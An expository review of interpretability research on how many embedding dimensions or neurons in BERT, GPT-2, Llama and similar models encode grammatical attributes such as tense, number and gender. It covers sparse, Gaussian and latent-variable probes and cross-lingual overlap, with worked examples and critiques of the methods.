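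Dimensions are likely to be correlated when a classifier uses all the layers of a transformer. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a dimension often has a similar value in neighbouring layers. A count of selected dimensions may therefore include near-copies, or a ranking may place one layer above another that contains almost the same information.

A dimension can have a large weight even if it contains no information about the property. Suppose dimension A is a tense signal plus some noise, and dimension B is only that noise. The classifier can recover the signal by subtracting B from A, so it gives both dimensions weights of the same size. But B alone predicts tense no better than guessing.

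Differences in scale cause another problem. If every value of a dimension becomes ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size produces the same predictions, so the dimension falls in the ranking even though its information is unchanged. Because the penalties are lower for smaller weights, the classifier may also rely more on dimensions with large values while still giving them small weights. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before training solves the problem of scale but not that of correlation.

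### Probes with a fixed number of neurons

The elastic net discourages a classifier from using many dimensions but does not set a maximum. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained *k-sparse* probes, which are linear classifiers with at most $k$ nonzero weights. It applied these probes to MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, rather than to dimensions of the residual stream.

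The study covered seven Pythia models, GPT-type transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its probes predicted more than 100 yes-or-no features, including parts of speech, verb tense, compound words, programming languages and facts about people.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because there are about 1.4 billion ways to pick three from a layer of 2,048, and the number grows rapidly with $k$. The team first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set among these. For larger $k$, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained it on the rest, repeating this until they had gone from 256 neurons to one.

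Retraining after each cut helps with correlated neurons. If two neurons carry the same information and one is cut, the other can take over its weight in the next round. But the final set will usually contain only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant in its dataset. To find them all, a researcher has to remove the selected neurons and repeat the search.

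Most features are absent from most tokens, so a probe could have high accuracy by always answering no. The team therefore used the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Together they can show how a neuron's activity differs from the label. In the largest model, one neuron had high recall but low precision for passive verbs. It was active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify nouns. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Both neurons follow grammar to some extent, but neither exactly matches an annotated category.

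If one neuron predicts a feature poorly but three together predict it well, there are at least two possible explanations. The feature may be in *superposition*, where a model represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons for different features. Or the feature may be a combination of simpler features. For example, three neurons for "female", "living" and "soccer player" would together identify living female soccer players, though none could do so alone.

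On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the effect varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as models grew. Results for parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models did best.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. Larger models may learn rarer features that smaller ones miss, while even small models learn basic grammar. Larger models may also split a broad feature into narrower ones, which makes a single neuron worse at predicting the broad feature. For instance, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

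Larger models also have more candidates, from about 12,000 MLP neurons in the smallest model to about 524,000 in the largest. The team reported the best layer for each model, so part of any improvement could come from having more neurons and layers to choose from.

### Testing each dimension with sentence pairs

Statistical tests can score each dimension separately, without a classifier that combines them. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (Karwa and Singh, 2025) does this with LDSP-10, a dataset of sentence pairs that differ in one property. A pair for tense might be "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly". The dataset has 1,000 pairs for each of nine properties, and 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences as a control. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the sentences.

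The researchers averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence's tokens to get one embedding per sentence. They used BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, another transformer. For each property, they then scored every dimension in three ways:

- The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* checks for a consistent shift between the two sentences. It takes the difference in each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For differences of +0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.5, the sum is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 out of a possible 10. The further the sum is from half the maximum, the smaller the p-value.
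- *Mutual information*, which Voita and colleagues used for position, here relates a dimension's value, divided into ten bins, to whether a sentence is the first or second in its pair.
- *Recursive feature elimination* trains a linear classifier to tell first sentences from second ones, drops the dimensions with the smallest weights and repeats until 20 remain.

They combined the results for dimension $d$ into an Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score, after rescaling each component to run from 0 to 1:

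$$\mathrm{EDI}_d = 0.6\,(-\log p_d) + 0.2\,M_d + 0.2\,R_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the p-value, $M_d$ is the mutual information, and $R_d$ is the absolute classifier weight, or 0 if the dimension was eliminated. The first two components avoid both problems with weights, because they don't change when a dimension is multiplied by a positive number and don't depend on the values of other dimensions. The third component still has both problems, but it makes up a smaller share of the total.

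The EDI score does not measure how strongly a model encodes a property. With 1,000 pairs, a small but consistent shift can have a tiny p-value. The rescaling also appears to be done separately for each property, in which case a score near 1 means only that one dimension ranked near the top on all three measures. In BERT, the highest score for synonyms (0.88) was almost the same as the highest for intensifiers such as "surprisingly" (0.89), although a classifier could separate the intensifier pairs far better than the synonym pairs.

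Classifiers trained on the top-ranked dimensions give the more useful results. Karwa and Singh added dimensions one at a time until accuracy reached 95% of the score for the full 768-dimensional vector.

| Property | Accuracy with all of BERT's dimensions | Dimensions needed: BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality ("is" or "could be") | 99.8% | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Polarity ("passed" or "failed") | 97.8% | 8 | 28 | 6 |
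| Quantity ("two" or "several") | 100% | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Negation | 99.3% | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Tense | 99.8% | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Intensifier | 99.3% | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Definiteness ("the" or "a") | 94.5% | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Voice (active or passive) | 100% | 30 | 1 | 263 |
| Synonyms | 74.0% | 392 | 26 | 7 |
| Control | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of BERT's 768 dimensions worked nearly as well as the full vector for classifying polarity. Voice needed one dimension in GPT-2 and 263 in MPNet. Because the counts vary so much between models, we can learn little from them about the properties themselves. The control row also shows that a small count is uninformative when the full vector does no better than guessing.

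It is hard to tell what the dimensions respond to because the paired sentences often differ in length as well as in the property tested. Passive sentences usually have more words than active ones, and adding "not" or an intensifier also lengthens a sentence. A dimension that tracks length could therefore classify several properties accurately. In GPT-2, the top 25 dimensions for intensifiers classified voice with 99.0% accuracy, and those for negation classified factuality with 99.8%. These results suggest that the dimensions are not specific to the property they were chosen for.

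A good score for the top dimensions also does not mean that the rest lack the information. The control pairs have no consistent difference, so the 25 dimensions with the highest scores for them should be close to an arbitrary selection. Yet a classifier using those dimensions identified tense in BERT with 91.5% accuracy.

The 100 lowest-ranked dimensions did much worse, at 46.3% for tense, which Karwa and Singh take as support for the ranking. However, some of these scores are too far below 50% to come from guessing, the lowest being 35.8% for synonyms in GPT-2. One possible cause is that some pairs were split, with one sentence in the training data and the other in the test data. A classifier that learned to recognise the training sentence would then tend to wrongly give its near-identical partner the same label. If so, the low-ranked dimensions may contain more information than their scores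 suggest.

### Why synonyms could not work

All three measures depend on the order of the sentences in a pair. This makes sense for tense, where the first sentence is always in the present and the second in the past. But if "The music was calming" is a synonym of "The music was soothing", the reverse is also true. Swapping the two sentences reverses the sign of every difference and switches both labels, even though the sentences are still synonyms.

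If the sentence order were random, positive and negative differences would balance out, and no dimension could predict which sentence came first. Karwa and Singh recognise that the labels are meaningless for this property. The failure is therefore not evidence that BERT spreads synonymy over many dimensions. The 74.0% accuracy cannot reflect synonymy either, and probably comes from a pattern in how the model generated the pairs, such as putting the more common word first.

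Synonymy is a relation between two sentences, unlike tense, which is a property of one. A suitable test would compare synonymous pairs with pairs that are similar but not synonymous, and look for dimensions where the absolute difference between the two sentences' values separates the groups.

Even for suitable properties, the ten dimensions that score best when tested separately may all carry the same information, so that using all ten is no better than using one. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this problem by using their Gaussian probe to score sets of dimensions together.

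### Key neurons for the next word's part of speech

The methods so far test for properties of the input. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) instead looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help determine whether the model's next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each.

Their data were unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus. They kept a sentence only if its real next word and ten continuations written by another language model all had the same category. This left clear cases, such as sentences that almost have to continue with a noun. They used half of the final set of 4,800 sentences to find the neurons and the other half to test them.

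They scored each neuron by *integrated gradients*, a method that estimates how much a value contributes to an output:

$$\frac{\bar f}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar f\right)}{\partial f}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the neuron's actual value and $P$ is the probability of the predicted category. The method increases the neuron's value from zero to $\bar f$ in $m = 10$ steps, measures how quickly $P$ changes at each step, and multiplies the average rate of change by $\bar f$. In Llama, each MLP neuron is the product of a linear value and a nonlinear gate, and the team scored the linear values.

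For each sentence, they marked the 5% of neurons in each layer with the highest scores. They then kept the 100 neurons marked most often for each category, and used a chi-squared test to remove neurons whose marks followed the overall proportions of the four categories. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

The team tested these neurons by training a classifier for each layer to predict the category of the next word. Accuracy averaged 84% overall, with an average of 73% for the first five layers and 92% for the last five. In the final layer, 97 neurons were enough to reach 91% accuracy.

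Saki Norouzi and colleagues trained their classifier on ones and zeros rather than activations. Each value recorded whether a neuron was among the top 5% for that sentence, based on scores computed from the model's own prediction. The inputs therefore already contained information about the answer. This may also explain why accuracy was highest in late layers, where a neuron's contribution depends most directly on which word the model predicts. Raw activations would have been a fairer test of the paper's conclusion that the activation patterns of a few neurons can predict the category.

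The team also set all 5,228 neurons to zero. The predicted word changed category in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when they disabled the same number of random neurons. This is better evidence that the neurons affect predictions, but it doesn't show that they specialise in grammar. Unlike most of the random neurons, the selected ones had high scores for contributing to predictions, so disabling them could disrupt the model's output in general. A closer comparison would disable neurons that had equally high scores but failed the chi-squared test. Disabling the neurons for one category at a time would show whether the noun neurons affect nouns more than verbs.

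## Selecting the most informative set of dimensions

To score dimensions as a set, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for the $k$ dimensions that together best predict an attribute's value on words outside the training data:

$$C^\star = \arg\max_{C \subseteq D,\ |C| = k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\left(v^{(n)} \mid \mathbf{h}_C^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the full list of dimensions, $C$ is a set of $k$ of them, and $\mathbf{h}_C^{(n)}$ contains the numbers in those dimensions for word $n$. The probe assigns a probability to each word's correct value, $v^{(n)}$, and the *log-likelihood* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It rises as the probabilities rise, and drops steeply when the probe gives nearly all the probability to a wrong value.

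This work dates from 2020, and its two main follow-ups date from 2022. All three studied BERT or models of the same generation, so their numbers do not describe current models.

### A search too large to run

A dimension's usefulness depends on which other dimensions are in the set, so the search must evaluate whole sets rather than single dimensions. BERT's 768 dimensions form about $10^{79}$ sets of 50. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this combinatorial explosion in every case.

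The usual shortcut is greedy search, which picks the best single dimension, then the one that helps most alongside the first, and so on. Even this takes a lot of computation for just one attribute in one language. The first step requires training 768 probes, one for each candidate dimension, the second requires 767, and all 50 steps together require 37,175. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues round the total up to 38,400 (50 × 768).

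Dalvi and colleagues avoided training a new probe for each set of dimensions by reusing one linear probe with the unwanted dimensions set to zero. However, weights learned for the full vector often do not suit a smaller set.

### One Gaussian for each value

The team solved this with a probe that they could fit once and then apply to any set of dimensions. It assumes that the embeddings that share a value, such as those of all past-tense verbs, follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Each distribution has a mean vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_v$, with one number per dimension, and a covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_v$, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together.

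A Gaussian over many dimensions determines the Gaussian over any subset of them, so no further training is needed. For example, to get the distribution for dimensions 3 and 17, one takes the third and seventeenth entries of the mean and the four entries of the covariance matrix where rows 3 and 17 cross columns 3 and 17.

Bayes' rule then turns the distributions into a prediction:

$$p(v \mid \mathbf{h}_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_C \mid \boldsymbol{\mu}_{v,C}, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_C \mid \boldsymbol{\mu}_{v',C}, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{v',C})}$$

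The term $\mathcal{N}(\cdot)$ is the height of a value's Gaussian at the word's position, and $p(v)$ is how common the value is. If two values' Gaussians are equally high at that position, the word gets the more common value. Because each value has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between two values can be a curve, such as an ellipse or a parabola, whereas a linear probe's boundary is always straight.

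Each Gaussian for BERT has 296,064 parameters, 768 for the mean and the rest for the covariance matrix, but the Latin training data contain only 231 words in the dative case. A covariance matrix estimated directly from so few words has zero variance in most directions, and the Gaussian density cannot be computed because its formula divides by that variance.

The team fixed this with a Bayesian prior, an assumption about the mean and covariance that the data then modify. With the settings they chose, the estimated covariance is, apart from a negligible term,

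$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_v = \frac{\mathbf{S}_v + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}_0}{N_v + 2d + 4}$$

where $N_v$ is the number of training words with the value and $d$ is the number of dimensions. $\mathbf{S}_v$ adds up how far those words lie from their mean, in every pair of dimensions. $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}_0$ contains the observed variance of each dimension and zeros elsewhere, so it guarantees some variation in every direction.

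This formula underestimates the variances when data are scarce. In BERT, the estimated variances are only about 13% of the observed ones for the 231 Latin datives, but 84% for the 8,129 present-tense verbs in the English training data. In fastText, which has 300 dimensions, the corresponding figures are 28% and 93%. Underestimated variances make the probe overconfident, so small treebanks put both kinds of embedding at a disadvantage, BERT more than fastText.

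With the Gaussians in place, greedy search is cheap:

1. Fit one Gaussian per value on the training words, using all the dimensions.
2. For each dimension not yet in the set, read off the probe for the set plus that dimension, and compute its log-likelihood on the validation words.
3. Add the dimension with the highest log-likelihood.
4. Repeat until the set has 50 dimensions, then measure its performance on the test words.

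The search continues to 50 dimensions even if the log-likelihood starts to fall, because a noisy dimension can increase the number of correct predictions while making the wrong ones more confident. The experiments for all 36 languages took less than three days on a single GPU.

### An example with three dimensions

Suppose that past and present verbs are equally common and that every dimension has a variance of 1 within each tense. The averages for the two tenses differ by 2 in dimension 1, by 1 in dimension 2, and by 0.8 in dimension 3. Within each tense, dimensions 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, and dimension 3 is independent of both.

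The best possible accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the tenses after allowing for correlation. For two dimensions with separations $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$\Delta^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2\rho ab}{1-\rho^2}$$

For dimensions 1 and 2, the squared distance is $(4 + 1 - 2)/0.75 = 4$, so the distance is 2, the same as for dimension 1 alone.

| Dimensions in the set | Distance between tenses | Accuracy |
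|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 65.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 2.15 | 85.9% |

Dimension 2 adds nothing because dimension 1 already predicts it. The correlation is 0.5, so a verb that is one unit higher on dimension 1 is, on average, half a unit higher on dimension 2. The gap between the tenses on dimension 2 is also exactly half the gap on dimension 1. Past and present verbs with the same value on dimension 1 therefore have the same average value on dimension 2. Greedy search picks dimension 1 first and then dimension 3, although dimension 3 is the weakest of the three on its own.

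The example also shows a problem with zeroing the inputs of a linear probe. The best linear probe for dimensions 1 and 2 gives dimension 2 a weight of zero. If a researcher then zeroes dimension 1, the probe's accuracy falls to chance, whereas a probe fitted to dimension 2 alone would be 69.1% accurate. The Gaussian probe avoids this problem because it stores means and covariances, which can be used to compute a separate classifier for each set of dimensions.

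Greedy search can still miss the best set. Suppose the example also has dimensions 4 and 5, which are independent of the first three, each separate the tenses by 1.5, and have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. Each is 77.3% accurate alone, but together they reach 93.3%. Greedy search still picks dimension 1 first, and adding the best second dimension then raises accuracy only to 89.4%. The number of dimensions greedy search needs to reach a given score is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number that would suffice.

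### A score that allows for guessing

The team measured accuracy but prioritized mutual information, which accounts for how common each value of the attribute is. Mutual information equals the attribute's entropy (its uncertainty, in bits) minus the uncertainty that remains once the dimensions are known.

The true remaining uncertainty is impossible to compute, so they estimated it from the probe's average log-probability for the correct value. An imperfect probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the result is a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. They then divided it by the attribute's entropy $H(V)$ to make attributes comparable:

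$$\mathrm{LBNMI}(C) = \frac{1}{H(V)}\ \max_{C' \subseteq C}\left[H(V) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 p\left(v^{(n)} \mid \mathbf{h}_{C'}^{(n)}\right)\right]$$

This is the *lower-bound normalised mutual information*. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than if it knew only how common each value is, and a score of 1 means it removes all uncertainty about the value.

Two equally common tenses have an entropy of 1 bit. A probe that always assigns the correct tense a probability of 80% leaves $0.32$ bits of uncertainty, so it scores 0.68. Dimension 1 in the example above, which has 84.1% accuracy, scores about 0.49. Overconfidence can lower the score sharply, because a single word whose correct tense gets a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to the total uncertainty.

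Adding a dimension to a set never lowers the true mutual information, but it can lower the estimate if the probe fits the new dimension badly. The formula handles this by taking the maximum estimate over all subsets of $C$.

For Latin, where the probe's 65% accuracy only matched the majority baseline, LBNMI was roughly zero for both fastText and BERT. The small treebank may be partly responsible, because of how the prior affects the variances when data are scarce.

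### Ten dimensions of fastText, 35 of BERT

The full study covered 36 languages, most of them European. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared fastText with the last layer of multilingual BERT. They dropped any attribute value with fewer than 100 word types in the training, validation or test data, which removed some rare forms, such as the Spanish future tense. This left English with two attributes, number and tense.

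Averaged over all languages and attributes, two dimensions of fastText gave an LBNMI of 0.306, about twice that of two BERT dimensions. The gap narrowed as the sets grew, to 0.053 at 50 dimensions. fastText gained little after about 10 dimensions, and BERT after about 35. These cutoffs are approximate because they are based on where the average curves level off, not on a fixed target score.

On this evidence, both embeddings are focal, fastText more so than BERT. But the two counts are close as shares of the whole vector, at 3.3% for fastText (10 of 300 dimensions) and 4.6% for BERT (35 of 768).

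The pattern held for every language except the two Indic languages, Hindi and Urdu, where BERT's top two dimensions contained more information than fastText's. At 50 dimensions, fastText had more information about most attributes, but BERT had more about animacy, gender and number.

Other differences between the two models could affect the comparison. The fastText vectors come from a separate model for each language, while multilingual BERT has to fit all its languages into the same 768 dimensions. fastText also uses spelling, which gives it direct access to endings such as *-ed*.

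A more serious concern is the assumption that the embeddings are Gaussian. The team found two fastText dimensions that are informative about number in Portuguese but whose values clearly do not form Gaussian clusters. The Gaussian probe did not favour this pair, and the team found it only by using a different kind of distribution. The search may have missed useful dimensions in other languages for the same reason.

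The assumption could also affect the counts of 10 and 35. In several languages, the estimated information about case eventually fell as dimensions were added. LBNMI uses the best estimate so far, so its curve stays flat when this happens. A flat curve may mean that the remaining dimensions add no information, or that the Gaussian probe can no longer use what they contain.

### A probe without the Gaussian assumption

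Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They returned to a linear classifier but trained it on many different subsets of the dimensions, so that the same weights would work reasonably well for any subset.

In their model, the set of dimensions $C$ is a *latent variable*, meaning one that the data do not reveal. The probability of a value is an average over every possible set:

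$$p_\theta(v \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(v \mid \mathbf{h}, C)\, p(C)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, and $p(C)$ treats all sets as equally likely. With 768 dimensions the sum has $2^{768}$ terms, so the team maximised a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_{C \sim q}\left[\log p_\theta\left(v^{(n)}, C \mid \mathbf{h}^{(n)}\right)\right] + H(q)\right)$$

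The new element is $q$, a distribution from which the training procedure draws sets of dimensions. The first term is higher when the classifier predicts well from sets that are likely under $q$. The second term is the entropy of $q$, which is higher when $q$ spreads its probability over many sets. The team found that multiplying the entropy term by 0.01 improved results slightly.

Each training step draws five sets from $q$ and replaces the dimensions outside each set with zeros. It then adjusts the weights to make the correct values more probable and shifts $q$ towards sets that gave good predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and greedy search runs as before. The linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which every draw from $q$ is the full set of dimensions.

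The team tried two forms of $q$. Both give every dimension $i$ a positive weight $w_i$.

- *Poisson sampling* includes each dimension independently, with probability $w_i/(1+w_i)$. With three dimensions that have weights of 3, 1 and 1, the probabilities are 75%, 50% and 50%.
- *Conditional Poisson sampling* first draws the size of the set, with all sizes equally likely. Among sets of that size, it then chooses in proportion to the product of their weights. For sets of two in the same example, the products are 3, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7.

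The difference affects which set sizes the classifier is trained on. If all 768 weights are 1, Poisson sampling usually produces sets of about 384 dimensions and almost never a set of 10. Conditional Poisson sampling produces small sets as often as large ones.

To compare the probes, the team drew 100 random sets of dimensions of each size from multilingual BERT and tested every probe on them. They did this for 29 language–attribute pairs in six languages. The table shows average normalised mutual information, without taking the maximum that keeps LBNMI from decreasing.

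| Probe | 10 dimensions | 50 | 250 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Linear, trained on the full vector | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −61.70 | −1,067.08 |

Scores for small sets are low because the sets were drawn at random rather than selected. Conditional Poisson did better than Poisson on these sets, as expected from the set sizes it trains on. The linear probe did best with the full vector, the only input it was trained on, and poorly with small sets.

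Despite its absurd-looking scores, the Gaussian probe had the highest accuracy of the four on random sets of 10 and 50 dimensions (69% and 80%). When it was wrong, it gave the right value almost no probability, and this problem grew with the size of the set. With greedy selection instead of random sets, the Gaussian probe was slightly ahead for the first few dimensions and far behind for larger sets.

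These results limit what one can conclude from the 2020 study. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that 50 selected dimensions gave about the same accuracy as the full vector, which suggests that the other 718 BERT dimensions add little. But the full vector seemed no better partly because the Gaussian probe used it badly. In the later comparison, that probe averaged 87% accuracy on the full vector, while the linear probe averaged 95%.

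For six of the 29 combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on every random set, to measure how much a probe can extract when it doesn't share its weights across sets. With 50 random dimensions, the retrained probes reached a normalised mutual information of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the conditional Poisson probe. With 250 random dimensions, they were 89% accurate, compared with 94% for the full vector. About a third of BERT's dimensions, chosen at random, therefore contained most of the information that a linear probe could extract, although selected sets reach a good score with far fewer dimensions.

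With the latent-variable probe, gender scores for Russian and Polish rose more slowly than those for Arabic and Portuguese as the set of dimensions grew. Russian and Polish have three genders, while Arabic and Portuguese have two, so the probe has more values to tell apart in Russian and Polish. A claim that gender is focal therefore needs to specify the language.

### Whether languages share dimensions

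Multilingual BERT has one set of 768 dimensions for all its languages, and it could mark plural nouns in Russian and Portuguese with the same dimensions or different ones. In their first comparison, Stańczak and colleagues found that the top 30 dimensions for grammatical number overlapped significantly among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic.

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested this on a much larger scale in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, with 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. They used the Poisson probe on the last layers of multilingual BERT and of two sizes of XLM-R, a similar model with more training data. They put all forms of a word, such as "eat" and "ate", in the same part of the data to keep the probe from succeeding by memorising words.

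For every category in every language, they selected the 50 most informative dimensions. On average, each pair of languages had about 10 of the 50 (20%) in common, compared with about 3 for two random sets of 50 out of 768.

For each pair of languages, the team calculated the probability that two random sets would overlap at least as much as the observed ones. They then corrected for the large number of pairs to limit false positives. The table shows the share of language pairs whose overlap was still significant.

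| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Person | 276 | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Comparison ("bigger", "biggest") | 10 | 20% | 90% | 50% |

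Among the categories with many pairs, number has an unusually high percentage of pairs with significant overlap. In most others, the majority of pairs had no significant overlap. But the correction is strict, so a low percentage does not rule out some sharing. The probability that two random sets of 50 out of 768 dimensions share at least 10 is about 0.0008, which is not low enough to pass a correction for 666 comparisons. The correction is weaker when there are fewer pairs, so the high percentages for the category of comparison, which has only 10 pairs, are hard to compare with those for larger categories.

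Overlap was generally lower for categories with many possible values, such as case. It was higher between closely related languages and for languages with more training text. Stańczak and colleagues found that average overlap was lower in XLM-R large than in XLM-R base. They suggest that a small model has to reuse dimensions across languages, while a large one has enough dimensions to keep languages separate. The table fits this account for most categories but not for number or part of speech, where the large model had more significant pairs. Some of that difference could come from the test, since random sets of dimensions overlap less when drawn from a longer vector, which makes the same observed overlap stronger evidence.

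Greedy selection may understate how many dimensions languages share. If two dimensions carry nearly the same information, the search might pick one in Czech and the other in Finnish, and they would not be counted as shared. The overlap could also overstate shared grammar if some dimensions are useful for almost any category. Comparing the dimensions selected for number in one language with those selected for tense in another would show whether this happens.

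A probe can also select overlapping dimensions for two languages even if the individual axes are not meaningful. If the model encodes plurals along the same direction in both languages, that direction lies closest to the same few axes, so the probe will tend to select the same dimensions.

### Later models

The closest follow-up on a GPT-type model is *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024). It applies the Poisson probe to versions of BLOOM with 560 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 46 natural languages. It again selects 50 dimensions for each category and measures their overlap between languages.

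In the smallest version, number and gender had the highest overlap, with peaks at layers 13 and 17 of 25. Averaged over the tested layers, the overlap was 15% for tense, 8% for mood and 7% for case. Chance would give about 5% in a vector of 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap for case was barely above chance.

At BLOOM's last layer, overlap dropped sharply for all 11 categories, whereas multilingual BERT and XLM-R have considerable overlap at theirs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, since BERT's last layer is trained to recover the word at its own position and BLOOM's is trained to predict the next word. Repeating the 2020 study on a GPT-type model, using only the last layer, could therefore give an unrepresentative result.

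They also probed copies of the model saved during training. When English and another language had more overlap, a model trained on a task in English tended to do better at it in the other language. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 across model sizes and tasks. In the two smaller versions, overlap almost disappeared at one point in training, and the affected copies also performed poorly in English. Wang and colleagues could not rule out an error in how those copies were saved.

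Other studies of sharing across languages examine different units or use different methods. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) uses interventions rather than probes, and reports that languages share agreement-sensitive neurons in GPT-type models. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) studies MLP neurons rather than dimensions of the residual stream. It reviews evidence less favourable to sharing, including a finding that similar languages do not necessarily share many neurons in BLOOM.

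There is good evidence that newer and larger models encode grammatical information, but much less about how many dimensions it takes. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes predicted English inflection, such as plural or past tense, with accuracy near 90% or above at every layer. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6, so memorising words cannot account for all of this accuracy. But the probes used the full vectors, so these results don't show whether the information is focal or dispersed.

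*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to selecting dimensions in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. It used LASSO, a linear probe with only the elastic net's L1 penalty, to select neurons that help distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. These neurons were spread over many layers, with a high concentration in the last one. Because grammaticality is a property of a whole sentence, this result does not indicate how models represent tense or number.

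Karwa and Singh counted dimensions for tense in BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, but they ranked the dimensions individually rather than selecting them as a set. None of these later studies repeats the counts of 10 and 35 on a large current model.

One reason may be that much of the later work on sparse representations moved to MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues chose these neurons for their privileged basis, and saw no reason to expect features to align with individual dimensions of the residual stream. The 2020 result that 35 such dimensions were enough is therefore somewhat surprising. Repeating the experiment on a current model would require including middle layers and using a probe that still works well on large sets of dimensions.

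## What a small number of dimensions does and does not show

If 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions predict an attribute about as well as a larger selection does, the other 733 may still contain the same information, and the score may depend more on the probe than on the dimensions. The result therefore does not show that BERT stores the attribute in those 35. Even if the axes are arbitrary, a search that picks the best few of hundreds of dimensions will find some that stand out.

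### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Earlier studies used the same probe to rank the dimensions and to judge the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov point out that the results then also depend on the strength of the probe, which can make a poor ranking look good or a good one look poor. To separate the probe's effect from the ranking's, they tested rankings from three methods with each of two classifiers.

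Dalvi and colleagues ranked dimensions in 2018 by the weights of a linear probe. Their procedure gives every label an equal number of places near the top, even if one label depends on ten dimensions and another on two. Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked each dimension by its average absolute weight over all labels. Another ranking is the order in which the greedy search of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues picks dimensions with the Gaussian probe.

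The third ranking, which they call Probeless, needs no classifier. It takes the average vector $q(z)$ of all words with the value $z$, and adds up the absolute differences between these averages:

$$r = \sum_{z, z'} \left| q(z) - q(z') \right|$$

The method gives each dimension a score and ranks the highest first. For past and present tense, the score is the gap between the dimension's average values in the two tenses. The method is fast, but it ignores correlations between dimensions. It also ignores how much a dimension varies within each tense, so a dimension with very large values can rank highly even if its past and present values mostly overlap.

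The experiments covered nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, Antverg and Belinkov used the three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random order. They gave the top $k$ dimensions of each to a linear and a Gaussian classifier, for values of $k$ up to 150.

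With the classifier held fixed, the normal order usually beat the random order, which usually beat the reversed order. All three methods therefore tend to rank informative dimensions above uninformative ones.

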